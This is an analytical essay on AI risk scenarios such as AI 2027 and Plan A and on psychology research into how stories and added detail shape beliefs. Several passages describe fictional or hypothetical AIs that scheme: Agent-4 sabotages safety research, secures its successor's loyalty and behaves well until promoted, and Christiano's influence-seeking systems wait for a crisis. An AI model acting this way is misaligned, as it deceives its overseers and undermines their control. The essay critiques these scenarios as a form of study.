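*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Cambridge AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, takes its title from a political narrative that companies and officials present as fact. In this narrative, America and China are both racing towards superintelligence, and whoever gets there first will dominate the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries compete over AI, but finds little evidence that China's government was making an all-out push for superintelligence. He warns that if Americans act as though it were, they may start the race they fear and make cooperation on safety harder.

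*AI 2027* is largely consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of 2025, since its fictional Chinese leader commits to AI only in mid-2026, when the American lead has become alarming. Kokotajlo's team expects China to start racing in response to what American companies build, while Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries about how China will respond to what Americans say.

Racing against a rival who is not keeping up has precedents. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was well ahead, and it continued its build-up after officials knew this. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, Hanna's reason for hurrying is that somebody worse would otherwise build advanced AI first. Her reason is persuasive in the same way, and just as hard for someone in the race to check.

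Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Myth, Power, and Agency* that AI in warfare seems inevitable partly because companies, investors and armies keep telling stories in which it is, and that these stories then justify buying more of it. One example is Ukraine, where politicians and technology firms describe the war as a laboratory. The essays show that people with money and power talk this way, but they don't establish how much less anyone would have spent if the talk had been different. Ukraine was also responding to an invasion.

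By June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between America and China to control AI. People who think the race was always real would have expected this, as would those who think talk of a race helped create it.

### One scheming machine

Plots also favour dangers that come from a single villain. *AI 2027* has Agent-4, Gwern's story has Clippy, and Iceman's has CelestAI. Each AI pursues a goal that people don't share, and the reader can follow its actions. A villain gives the humans something to discover, and the discovery gives a few of them a chance to be heroes. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds signs of sabotage, and the right people are present at the critical moment.

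SE Gyges thinks *AI 2027* makes Agent-4 implausibly slow. Agent-4 has good access to networks and far exceeds human ability, yet it doesn't escape its data centre, bribe anyone or arrange a change of management at OpenBrain. It works on a plan that will take months, which gives a committee time to respond. Gyges argues that the plot needs a threat for the officials to be heroes, but a faster one would leave them with nothing to do. A defender replied that Agent-4 is busy making its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. If that works, OpenBrain will voluntarily put Agent-5 in charge of almost everything, and a clumsy escape could ruin the plan.

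The defender has the better explanation of Agent-4's motives. An AI that expects to be promoted has good reason to behave until then. But the evidence still appears at a convenient time, after Agent-4 has become dangerous and before it has won, and it is only strong enough to divide a committee. A real company might get such evidence a year too late, never get it, or get it from a model too weak to do much harm. Readers who have seen one investigation arrive just in time may expect the next one to do the same.

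### Failure without a villain

Some well-known stories about AI have no villain. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, doubted that a catastrophe would involve a malicious machine that suddenly surprises its makers. In his first story, people train AI systems to improve whatever is easy to measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and getting customers to say they are satisfied is easier than helping them. As AI takes over more decisions, the figures improve while the things they were supposed to track get worse. People can still complain, but they gradually lose the ability to understand or change what has gone wrong, and there is no day when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

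Christiano's second story includes AI systems that seek influence. They behave well for years because doing so gains them influence, until a crisis such as a war or natural disaster causes many of them to fail at once. Because many such systems are spread through the economy, the crisis doesn't depend on whether someone catches one of them in a lie.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, is about disasters that have no central character. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful AI systems instead of one. In the main story, companies automate their management and then the rest of their work, because those that don't are less profitable. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Each does what it is supposed to do, but people find it harder and harder to tell whether the companies as a whole benefit them. Eventually,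 the companies use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story in several versions, including one where management is automated first and another where engineering is. He wanted to show that the result hardly depends on who does what, as long as competition keeps rewarding the same behaviour. If a careful chief executive replaces a reckless one, a different company takes the business. It is hard to write a thriller that way, because readers need the hero's choice to matter.

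*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, turns this idea into an argument about institutions. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Institutions serve people reasonably well partly because of this dependence, as well as because of laws and elections. If AI does the work, generates most of the tax revenue and fights the wars, the dependence ends, even though nobody has seized power. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes has less reason to refuse. None of this requires a scheming AI or a sudden leap in ability.

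Catching a scheming AI like Agent-4 would do little to prevent the outcome in Critch's economy, where a perfect lie detector could confirm that every AI is honestly doing its job. People worried about scheming would look for sabotage, hidden reasoning and escape attempts, while people worried about gradual disempowerment would ask how much income still comes from human work and whether voters can still reverse decisions made by AI systems. If the public learns about AI risk mainly from thrillers, people will see the first kind of evidence as important and the second as ordinary economic news.

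Stories of slow failure also rely on a convenient assumption, that nobody responds effectively for years. People sometimes notice that a measure has stopped working, and governments have broken up companies and banned profitable products. The authors reply mainly that competition punishes whoever acts alone and that AI will make the problem harder to see. These stories are also harder to test than *AI 2027*, which has OpenBrain reach a certain revenue in a certain month, because they set no date by which the decline should have happened.

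Some stories don't fit clearly on one side. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the AI is obedient and a handful of people control it, so almost everyone else depends on their goodwill. Kokotajlo said in 2026 that people who lose their jobs to AI may also lose political power, because governments will have less reason to care about them. Kulveit has much the same worry, but the scenario's focus on the committee's vote on Agent-4 leaves little room for it.

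### Whether alignment is possible because the story needs it

One reader who treated the scenarios as science fiction noticed that they never consider whether aligning a superintelligence might be impossible, and suspected a narrative reason. If alignment is impossible, the only possible stories are that people build superintelligence and die, or that they don't build it and survive. Neither story gives the characters much to do, unlike a quest to solve a problem that is hard but not impossible.

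Kokotajlo's team wrote the deadly ending first and already had a complete story when they finished it, which counts against a strong version of this claim. They also did not treat alignment as solvable only for the sake of the plot, since Kokotajlo has said outside the story that he thinks the problem can probably be solved with enough time.

He is much less hopeful about how long it would take. He said in 2026 that a few months would probably not be enough, that he would expect more than a year, and that human researchers working alone might not manage it in a decade. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from shutting down Agent-4 to an aligned superintelligence in about half a year. It has very capable AIs to help, which makes that speed somewhat more plausible. But the tight deadline that makes the vote exciting also means that alignment has to be quick as well as possible,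 because China is so close behind that a ten-year research programme would have lost the race.

The omission affects which policies readers will support. If alignment might be impossible, or might take a century, the sensible policy is not to build such systems until somebody knows whether they can be aligned and how long that would take. A story in which careful people succeed makes that policy look timid. *AI 2027* doesn't argue against the policy, and readers could finish both endings without considering it.

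### An agreement as the plot

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the rival becomes a partner. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, but the American government makes only good decisions, "by narrative fiat" in Alexander's phrase. Other countries behave as they plausibly would and cheat when it benefits them. After several frightening incidents, the President proposes that the United States and China regulate AI together. China agrees because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie.

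Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, and all are in places that America or China can control. Inspectors track new chips from the factory. The two governments find existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide, then move the chips to sites that the other country can audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of the chips.

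The deadline now comes from the remaining 1.5 percent of chips instead of from the rival. A job that would occupy all of a country's chips for one month would take 1.5 percent of them about five and a half years. The team calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Alexander mentions other reasons not to wait too long, including that treaties rarely last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

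The two countries therefore continue, but slowly. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres, and set them to work on alignment. The economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036, only about 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live very well on a citizen's dividend. If the deal collapses, the new computers are supposed to be destroyed. America might build its data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a war. Around 2040, when everybody is satisfied that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

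The plot is more convincing about how an agreement could work than about whether one will happen, since it assumes that America will show good judgment. The team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of being tried, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it is tried. Together, these figures imply a roughly 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Alexander offers the plan mainly as a minimum standard. He wants people to ask whether a politician's alternative proposal for AI would lead anywhere as good.

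Readers on LessWrong mostly praised the scenario's detail and argued about the plan. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader from an organization that had helped produce the scenario called it a tremendous contribution. This reader said it wasn't the best plan they had seen, but was the most thoroughly written up. They thought restricting the supply of chips would be safer than allowing huge numbers of them and trying to hold back research into better algorithms. Others preferred Plan S, a much longer halt that the scenario describes briefly. The team replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

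The sharpest technical objection came from a commenter who feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish or even tell each other. Plan A tries to slow such research, but it also requires companies to reveal how they train their models. If a new algorithm needed a tenth of the computing power, the job that took five and a half years on the hidden chips would take less than seven months. The team answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors from both countries knew the algorithm, both governments could secretly use it.

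A reader on AI Futures Project's blog admired the scenario but found its politics thin. The scenario assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem, but the reader thought most politicians see them as separate. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that Washington had seen a race all along, and both sides offered only impressions. The reader also asked why no president in the story takes over the AI companies, given that the government has the legal tools, voters dislike the companies, and a candidate who promised a takeover would beat rivals with milder plans. If superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify inspectors from Beijing in American data centres, it is hard to see why private firms would still own it.

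## What experiments show about persuasion by stories

Psychologists measure how much a story changes people's minds by randomly assigning some people to read it and others to read something unrelated or nothing, then comparing their answers. Online comments on *AI 2027* and *Plan A* can't show the size of this effect, because the people who write them chose to read the story and mostly had views on AI beforehand.

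Much of this research uses the idea of transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back slightly changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) defined transportation as a blend of attention, mental images and feelings, all focused on the story, and wrote a questionnaire to measure it.

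### Measuring absorption

The questionnaire has 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Eleven of them apply to any story and cover, for example, how easily readers could picture the events, how much they wanted to learn the ending, and how much their mind wandered (which lowers the score). The other four are about how vividly readers imagined particular characters or places.

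Green and Brock mostly used "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death. They also wrote a dull version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. Among 38 students, the murder version averaged about 74 on the questionnaire and the dull version about 62, so scores do depend on the story.

*Friendship Is Optimal* would probably score high on the questions about characters. *AI 2027* might score low on them, since its officials have no names or faces, but high on wanting to learn the ending. Absorption also depends on the reader. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) gave 152 students a story about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion. Those who already knew something about its themes were more absorbed, and the more absorbed readers found the story more realistic. People who follow the AI industry may likewise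 be absorbed by details about OpenBrain that don't interest a newcomer.

### Why absorbed readers might change their minds

Readers of an argumentative essay can stop at each point and think of objections. A story seldom states its conclusion, and stopping to dispute it would spoil the reader's enjoyment. Green and Brock therefore expected absorbed readers to argue back less. They also expected them to grow fond of the characters, adopt some of their beliefs, and treat events in the story a little like personal experience. In a review of the research since then, Green and Appel (2024) still include reduced resistance among the likely effects of absorption.

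To test the first idea, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the murder story and circle any "false notes", passages that didn't ring true. The more absorbed half circled about 4 on average, and the less absorbed half more than 10. This fits the theory, but the cause could run the other way, because a reader who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to stay absorbed. The evidence about characters is weaker. Absorbed readers liked Katie and her sister more, but this helped explain only one of the belief changes that Green and Brock examined.

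Their largest experiment with the murder story had 274 students. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers usually report effects in this unit, written *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 62 percent of the lower group. With no effect at all, the figure would be 50 percent.

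However, nobody had assigned these students to be absorbed, so people who already thought the world violent may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict who became absorbed.

In a stronger test, Green and Brock tried to reduce absorption by telling some readers to look for words too hard for a fourth grader. This hardly worked with the murder story, because some students got caught up in it and forgot the task. It worked better with a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. Absorption fell from 64 to 59, and agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship fell from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. Students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50. This is the paper's best evidence that absorption causes belief change, but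 the difference is small. It was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well students remembered the story, though it remained significant in a second check of comprehension.

The murder at the mall really happened. Green and Brock took it from a bestseller by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland about how people die. A true story can establish that such a murder is possible, but it is almost no evidence about how often people are stabbed in malls, and that was one of the beliefs that differed between more and less absorbed readers. AI stories carry the same risk even when every step in them is possible, because a reader may come away with a higher estimate of how likely the events are. (Detailed scenarios have a further effect on probability judgements, which is a separate subject.)

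### Fact, fiction and fake

Green and Brock told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were in the story and hardly any to their beliefs. The researchers then told a third group that the story was a doctor's dream, which made no difference either.

In the experiment with the dream, about a third of the students gave the wrong answer when asked whether the story was true, although the label was on every page. Green and Brock suspected that vivid detail made the murder feel like a memory of a real event. For the story about the boy and the dog, they made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading. Nearly everyone then remembered the label, but it still didn't affect their beliefs.

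Readers seem to expect fiction to be less reliable than news. Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, asked 135 students what they expected from different kinds of story. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated news a little above 4 for trustworthiness and usefulness, fiction about 3, and fake stories, which are written to deceive, about 2.

Appel and Malečkar then ran an experiment with 186 members of a British online panel. One group read a version of the murder story, just under a thousand words long, and a control group read a different story by the same author. Everyone then rated how dangerous psychiatric patients are, on a scale from 1 to 7.

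| Label | Average rating of danger | Difference from control (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Control story, no label | 3.90 | |
| Non-fiction | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Fiction | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Fake | 4.46 | 0.59 |

These effects are large. A *d* of 1.12 means that the average reader of the "fiction" version considered patients more dangerous than about 87 percent of the control group did. Even among people who had just learned that the story was a deception, views shifted more than half as much as among those who thought it was news. The "fake" label seems to have reduced the effect partly by making readers less absorbed in the story.

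Each labelled group had only about 40 people, so the result doesn't prove that fact and fiction persuade equally well. The data are compatible with fiction being anywhere from 0.6 standard deviations more persuasive than non-fiction to 0.3 less. *Amazing but true*, a 2014 study of truth labels, did find signs that readers rely more on stories presented as factual when they update their beliefs about the world.

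In Appel and Malečkar's experiment, people who enjoy hard thinking believed the story less when it was labeled fake than when it was labeled news, while the fake label made no clear difference for everyone else. Many readers of AI scenarios probably enjoy hard thinking, so they may pay more attention to labels than the average person. The story itself shifted readers who seek out strong feelings by about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale, and those who don't by about 0.5.

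### False facts from stories

Readers also pick up incidental facts from stories, including false ones. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had participants read short stories that contained some factual errors and then take a general knowledge test. Participants used the stories to answer questions, even where the stories were wrong, and did so more after reading them repeatedly. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also tended to think they had known the facts before the experiment, including false ones that people rarely gave as answers without reading the stories.

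Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students in advance that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the errors just as much as they did without a warning. Using easier stories, which should have left more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference either. Having to press a key each time they noticed an error reduced students' reliance on the errors but didn't eliminate it.

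Absorption does not seem to fully explain why readers pick up errors from stories. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, compared stories with plain lists of sentences containing the same false references. Readers found the stories more engaging but picked up more errors from the lists, probably because people reading a story concentrate on how events connect and pay less attention to incidental details.

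These results suggest that *AI 2027* and similar scenarios may affect readers in two ways. Someone following the plot may forget the size of the stolen file but remember that China steals the model. The figures in side panels and footnotes look more like a list, and a reader who studies them may later recall an invented number and forget that it was invented. However, the experiments used facts that people could look up. A claim made in 2025 about 2027 was not yet true or false, so a reader who absorbed it had not necessarily learned something false.

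### Whether the effect lasts

People often forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself. If readers discount a claim because it comes from a novel, they may stop discounting it once they forget the source, and the story could become more persuasive with time. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether a story's influence on beliefs grows after reading. Most of their 81 participants in Cologne read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping. Its characters make sixteen factual claims, eight of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Some participants rated the matching statements on a nine-point scale straight afterwards, and others did so two weeks later. Belief in the truth was lower among these readers than among people who had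 read an unrelated story, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers tested immediately were also less sure of their answers than normal, but confidence was about normal among those tested two weeks later.

The evidence for growth is weaker than the title suggests. Each of those two figures has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 0.13, so the growth of 0.27 has a standard error of √(0.13² + 0.13²), or about 0.18, and could easily be due to chance. Appel and Richter's significant result compares false claims with true ones, and beliefs about the true ones had drifted slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment gives good evidence that the effect was still present after two weeks, but only weak evidence that it grew.

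A much larger body of evidence suggests that effects usually shrink over time. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with more than 24,000 participants. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations immediately after the story and 0.20 in later measurements. These averages come mostly from different experiments, but almost every experiment that measured a story's effect at both times found a decline. Some effects still lasted more than a year.

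Another early result did not hold up. According to Appel and Richter, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis found in 1997 that students were harder to persuade when a story took place at their own university, presumably because they read it more critically. Wheeler, Green and Brock tried to reproduce this two years later, but their stories persuaded readers whatever the setting. A familiar setting may therefore protect readers less than one would hope, which matters for scenarios set in the White House and at a company much like OpenAI.

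### Stories compared with statistics and arguments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, which gives a steadier estimate than any one of them. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding beliefs that agree with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation *r* converts to the earlier measure by

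*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²),

so these are effects of about 0.35 and 0.39. The correlation for behaviour was a little higher, at 0.23, but Braddock and Dillard had only five studies of it. They got mixed results on whether fiction works differently from fact.

Other averages are lower. Rahmani and colleagues found an overall effect of 0.24, with about 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary life. The field figure is not clearly different from zero. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063, or a *d* of about 0.13. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. This is a reason not to expect too much of *AI 2027*, which most people read as text, although a patient's story in a health leaflet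 is very different from a thriller.

These figures mainly measure whether a story has any effect. An author deciding between a scenario and an essay needs to know whether a story has more effect than an argument with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons and no significant advantage for stories. Their best estimate for attitudes favours stories by 0.44, but the plausible range runs from −0.54 to 1.43, which leaves the question open. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people are willing to sit through them. Far more people will probably finish a story about a stolen AI than a report on model security, so the story could have a larger total effect even if it persuades each reader less.

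*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, reports that statistics have more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while personal stories have more effect on intentions. For example, statistics would be better at convincing people that a disease is common, and a patient's story would be better at getting them to book a test. If this carries over to AI, the supplements to *AI 2027* should do more than the narrative to change what readers believe about dates, and the narrative should do more to make them want to act. An author who wants readers to act only on well-founded beliefs would need them to read both.

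### Experiments on AI risk messages

Emily Bender and others have complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Participants saw either no headlines or five, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

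The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the next, larger experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

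This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that worry about one danger automatically pushes out worry about another. But a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a newspaper has limited space and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Bender's concern is partly about such institutions, which the ratings don't measure.

Campaigners care more about whether worried people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the story concerns them. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. As advocates, they have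 a practical interest in finding a message that works, but their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people already worry more about present harms.

The two papers also suggest that *AI 2027*, which covers job losses only briefly, may be a poor way to reach people who worry mainly about their jobs.

A set of headlines is not a story, however, even if researchers call it a narrative. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people a long scenario such as *AI 2027*, or one that compares a story about AI risk with an argument making the same point. Such an experiment would need to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, each group needs roughly

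16 / *d*²

people. If a story beats an essay by 0.1 standard deviations, that means about 1,600 readers of each, all willing to finish a long text.

It would also be hard to decide what counts as persuasion. Green and Brock could say in advance which beliefs their murder story supported, but readers of *AI 2027* can come away afraid of misaligned AI or determined to beat China. A test would have to measure both reactions, as well as how likely readers think each main step is. Researchers could also ask how much AI matters to readers compared with other issues. A scenario may have most effect on this, since someone can reject every date in *AI 2027* and still start paying attention to AI. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether stories change the importance people give an issue, too few for a firm answer.

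Until someone runs such a study, the older experiments are only a rough guide. Many of them tested students, who read a few pages because a course required it and answered questions within the hour. Readers of *AI 2027* mostly chose it, could stop at any point, and may have gone on to read its critics. They also had more at stake than students asked about violence in shopping malls. Some of these differences should make the scenario more persuasive and others less, so a figure such as 0.24 may not apply to it.

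### What a label can do for a scenario

AI Futures Project calls *AI 2027* a scenario and a best guess, and *Plan A* a recommendation. If these labels work the way the labels "fact" and "fiction" do, they will have little effect on what most readers come to believe. Some will miss the label and others will forget it. Even those who remember it may not consider it when they judge how plausible the events are.

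The label "recommendation" also covers only what the authors want to happen, not how likely it is. A reader can accept that *Plan A* is a recommendation and still finish it with a much higher estimate of the chance that America and China will make a deal, after reading about them making one. The team's own low estimate of the chance that anyone tries such a plan directly addresses that mistake. A figure like this would probably help most beside the scene in which the two governments agree, where readers are about to form an impression. The health research offers some support for this, since it suggests that numbers change beliefs better than stories do, but nobody has tried it on an AI scenario.

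Labels are more useful for holding authors to account, because a team that has called a date a forecast can't later say it was only telling a story. This works even if the label doesn't change how readers respond.

Marsh and Fazio's result is the least discouraging for anyone who wants careful readers, because students relied less on errors when they had to mark them. A scenario's website could copy this by, for instance, asking readers how likely they think the theft of Agent-2 is before showing them the next chapter. This would not work quite as well as in the laboratory, because the students already knew enough to recognize at least some of the false statements, while a reader in April 2025 could not know what would happen in February 2027.

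## Why added detail makes a scenario more convincing and less likely

Suppose one group of readers estimates the chance that China will steal an American company's best AI model in 2027. Another group estimates the chance that China will steal the model and that the two countries will then move forces around Taiwan, as happens in *AI 2027*. The estimate for both events should not be higher than the estimate for the theft alone, because every future that contains both also contains the theft. For any events A and B,

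P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A and B together are as probable as A alone only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. Adding a detail that might not come true therefore makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul for their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Poland's communist government had imposed martial law the previous December, so a Soviet invasion did not seem far-fetched.

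One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. The average was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

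Two similar questions had the same result, one put to 245 students and the other to the forecasters.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30 percent fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

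Tversky and Kahneman think that people drift towards an easier question. The correct calculation is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a Soviet invasion of Poland had a 2 percent chance, and a break in relations would follow an invasion 20 percent of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4 percent. But people more naturally think about how the Americans would react if Soviet tanks entered Warsaw, so they think of the 20 percent first and their estimate is too high. The effect was weaker for oil, probably because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices without any prompting.

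Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction to 171 students, who ranked possible findings of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did. The version with the motive has to be less probable, because he could also have killed for revenge or in self-defence. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, Agent-4's quiet sabotage of safety research would seem arbitrary if readers didn't learn that it wants its successor to be loyal to it.

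The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies. The blogger Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with his approach but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings. The exact wording of the question seems to matter. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine a hundred worlds that all start from April 2025, count those in which China steals the model, and then count how many of those go on to a confrontation over Taiwan, which can't be more than the first count.

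### Imagined outcomes

Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without an added cause. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. The students knew the exercise was hypothetical, as Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*.

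Some of the students also had to explain the imagined victory, and this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event to be more likely when it comes easily to mind. If so, a scenario's vivid images may persuade readers as much as its chain of causes does. The effect was limited in a second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a championship football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not change the win-loss record they predicted.

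The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a larger effect in experts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on about twenty years of scoring political predictions, and one chapter tests the scenario exercises that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock had experts imagine several futures for Canada, including ways it might break up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib (2006).

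Every future had become easier to believe, though the probabilities should still have added up to 100 percent. An expert whose probabilities total 158 percent would have to cut a 40 percent estimate to about 25 percent to bring the total back to 100. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that then didn't happen. In his chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte notes that the evidence on accuracy is limited but that more detail made the totals worse.

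The exercises misled the better forecasters most. Tetlock called experts who rely on one big theory hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas and criticize themselves foxes. Foxes usually predict better, but they were more willing to take each imagined future seriously, especially in their own specialty. When they learned that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, hedgehogs mostly went back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. Open-minded people who know the AI industry well may therefore be the readers whose probabilities a good AI scenario distorts most. Its writers could be affected too. The tabletop exercises that Kokotajlo's team ran could have made a takeover seem more likely to them, whether or not it was.

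Planners can reply that they don't use scenarios to estimate probabilities, and *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, an academic review, classes scenario planning as a non-forecasting method. But Tetlock's experts still changed their probability estimates after considering scenarios.

A simple check is to make sure the probabilities of all possible outcomes total 100 percent. *Better forecasting*, by Collins, reports that some participants in later forecasting tournaments learned this rule as part of their training in scenario development. A reader of *AI 2027* can apply it by giving a probability to each of its two endings and another to everything else. The reader will probably give "everything else" too little, because no story describes it.

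Trying to list many other futures could backfire. Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves less assertive, apparently because the last few were hard to think of. Someone who struggles to invent a tenth alternative to *AI 2027* might similarly decide that there aren't many.

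### Yudkowsky's two warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied these findings to stories about the future long before *AI 2027*. In his September 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, he asked how the Istanbul forecasters could have avoided the mistake, since none of them saw both versions of the question. He thought the word "and" should have alarmed them. In a companion essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details.

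He proposed adding up the "absurdity" of each claim, which he defined as the logarithm of its probability. Measured in bits, this is

absurdity = −log₂ P.

A claim with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of improbability to a story, and one with a probability of 1/16 adds four. A story that needs both claims to be true has five bits, or a probability of 1/32, if the claims are independent or each probability already takes the earlier claims as given. People tend to average instead of adding, so a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one.

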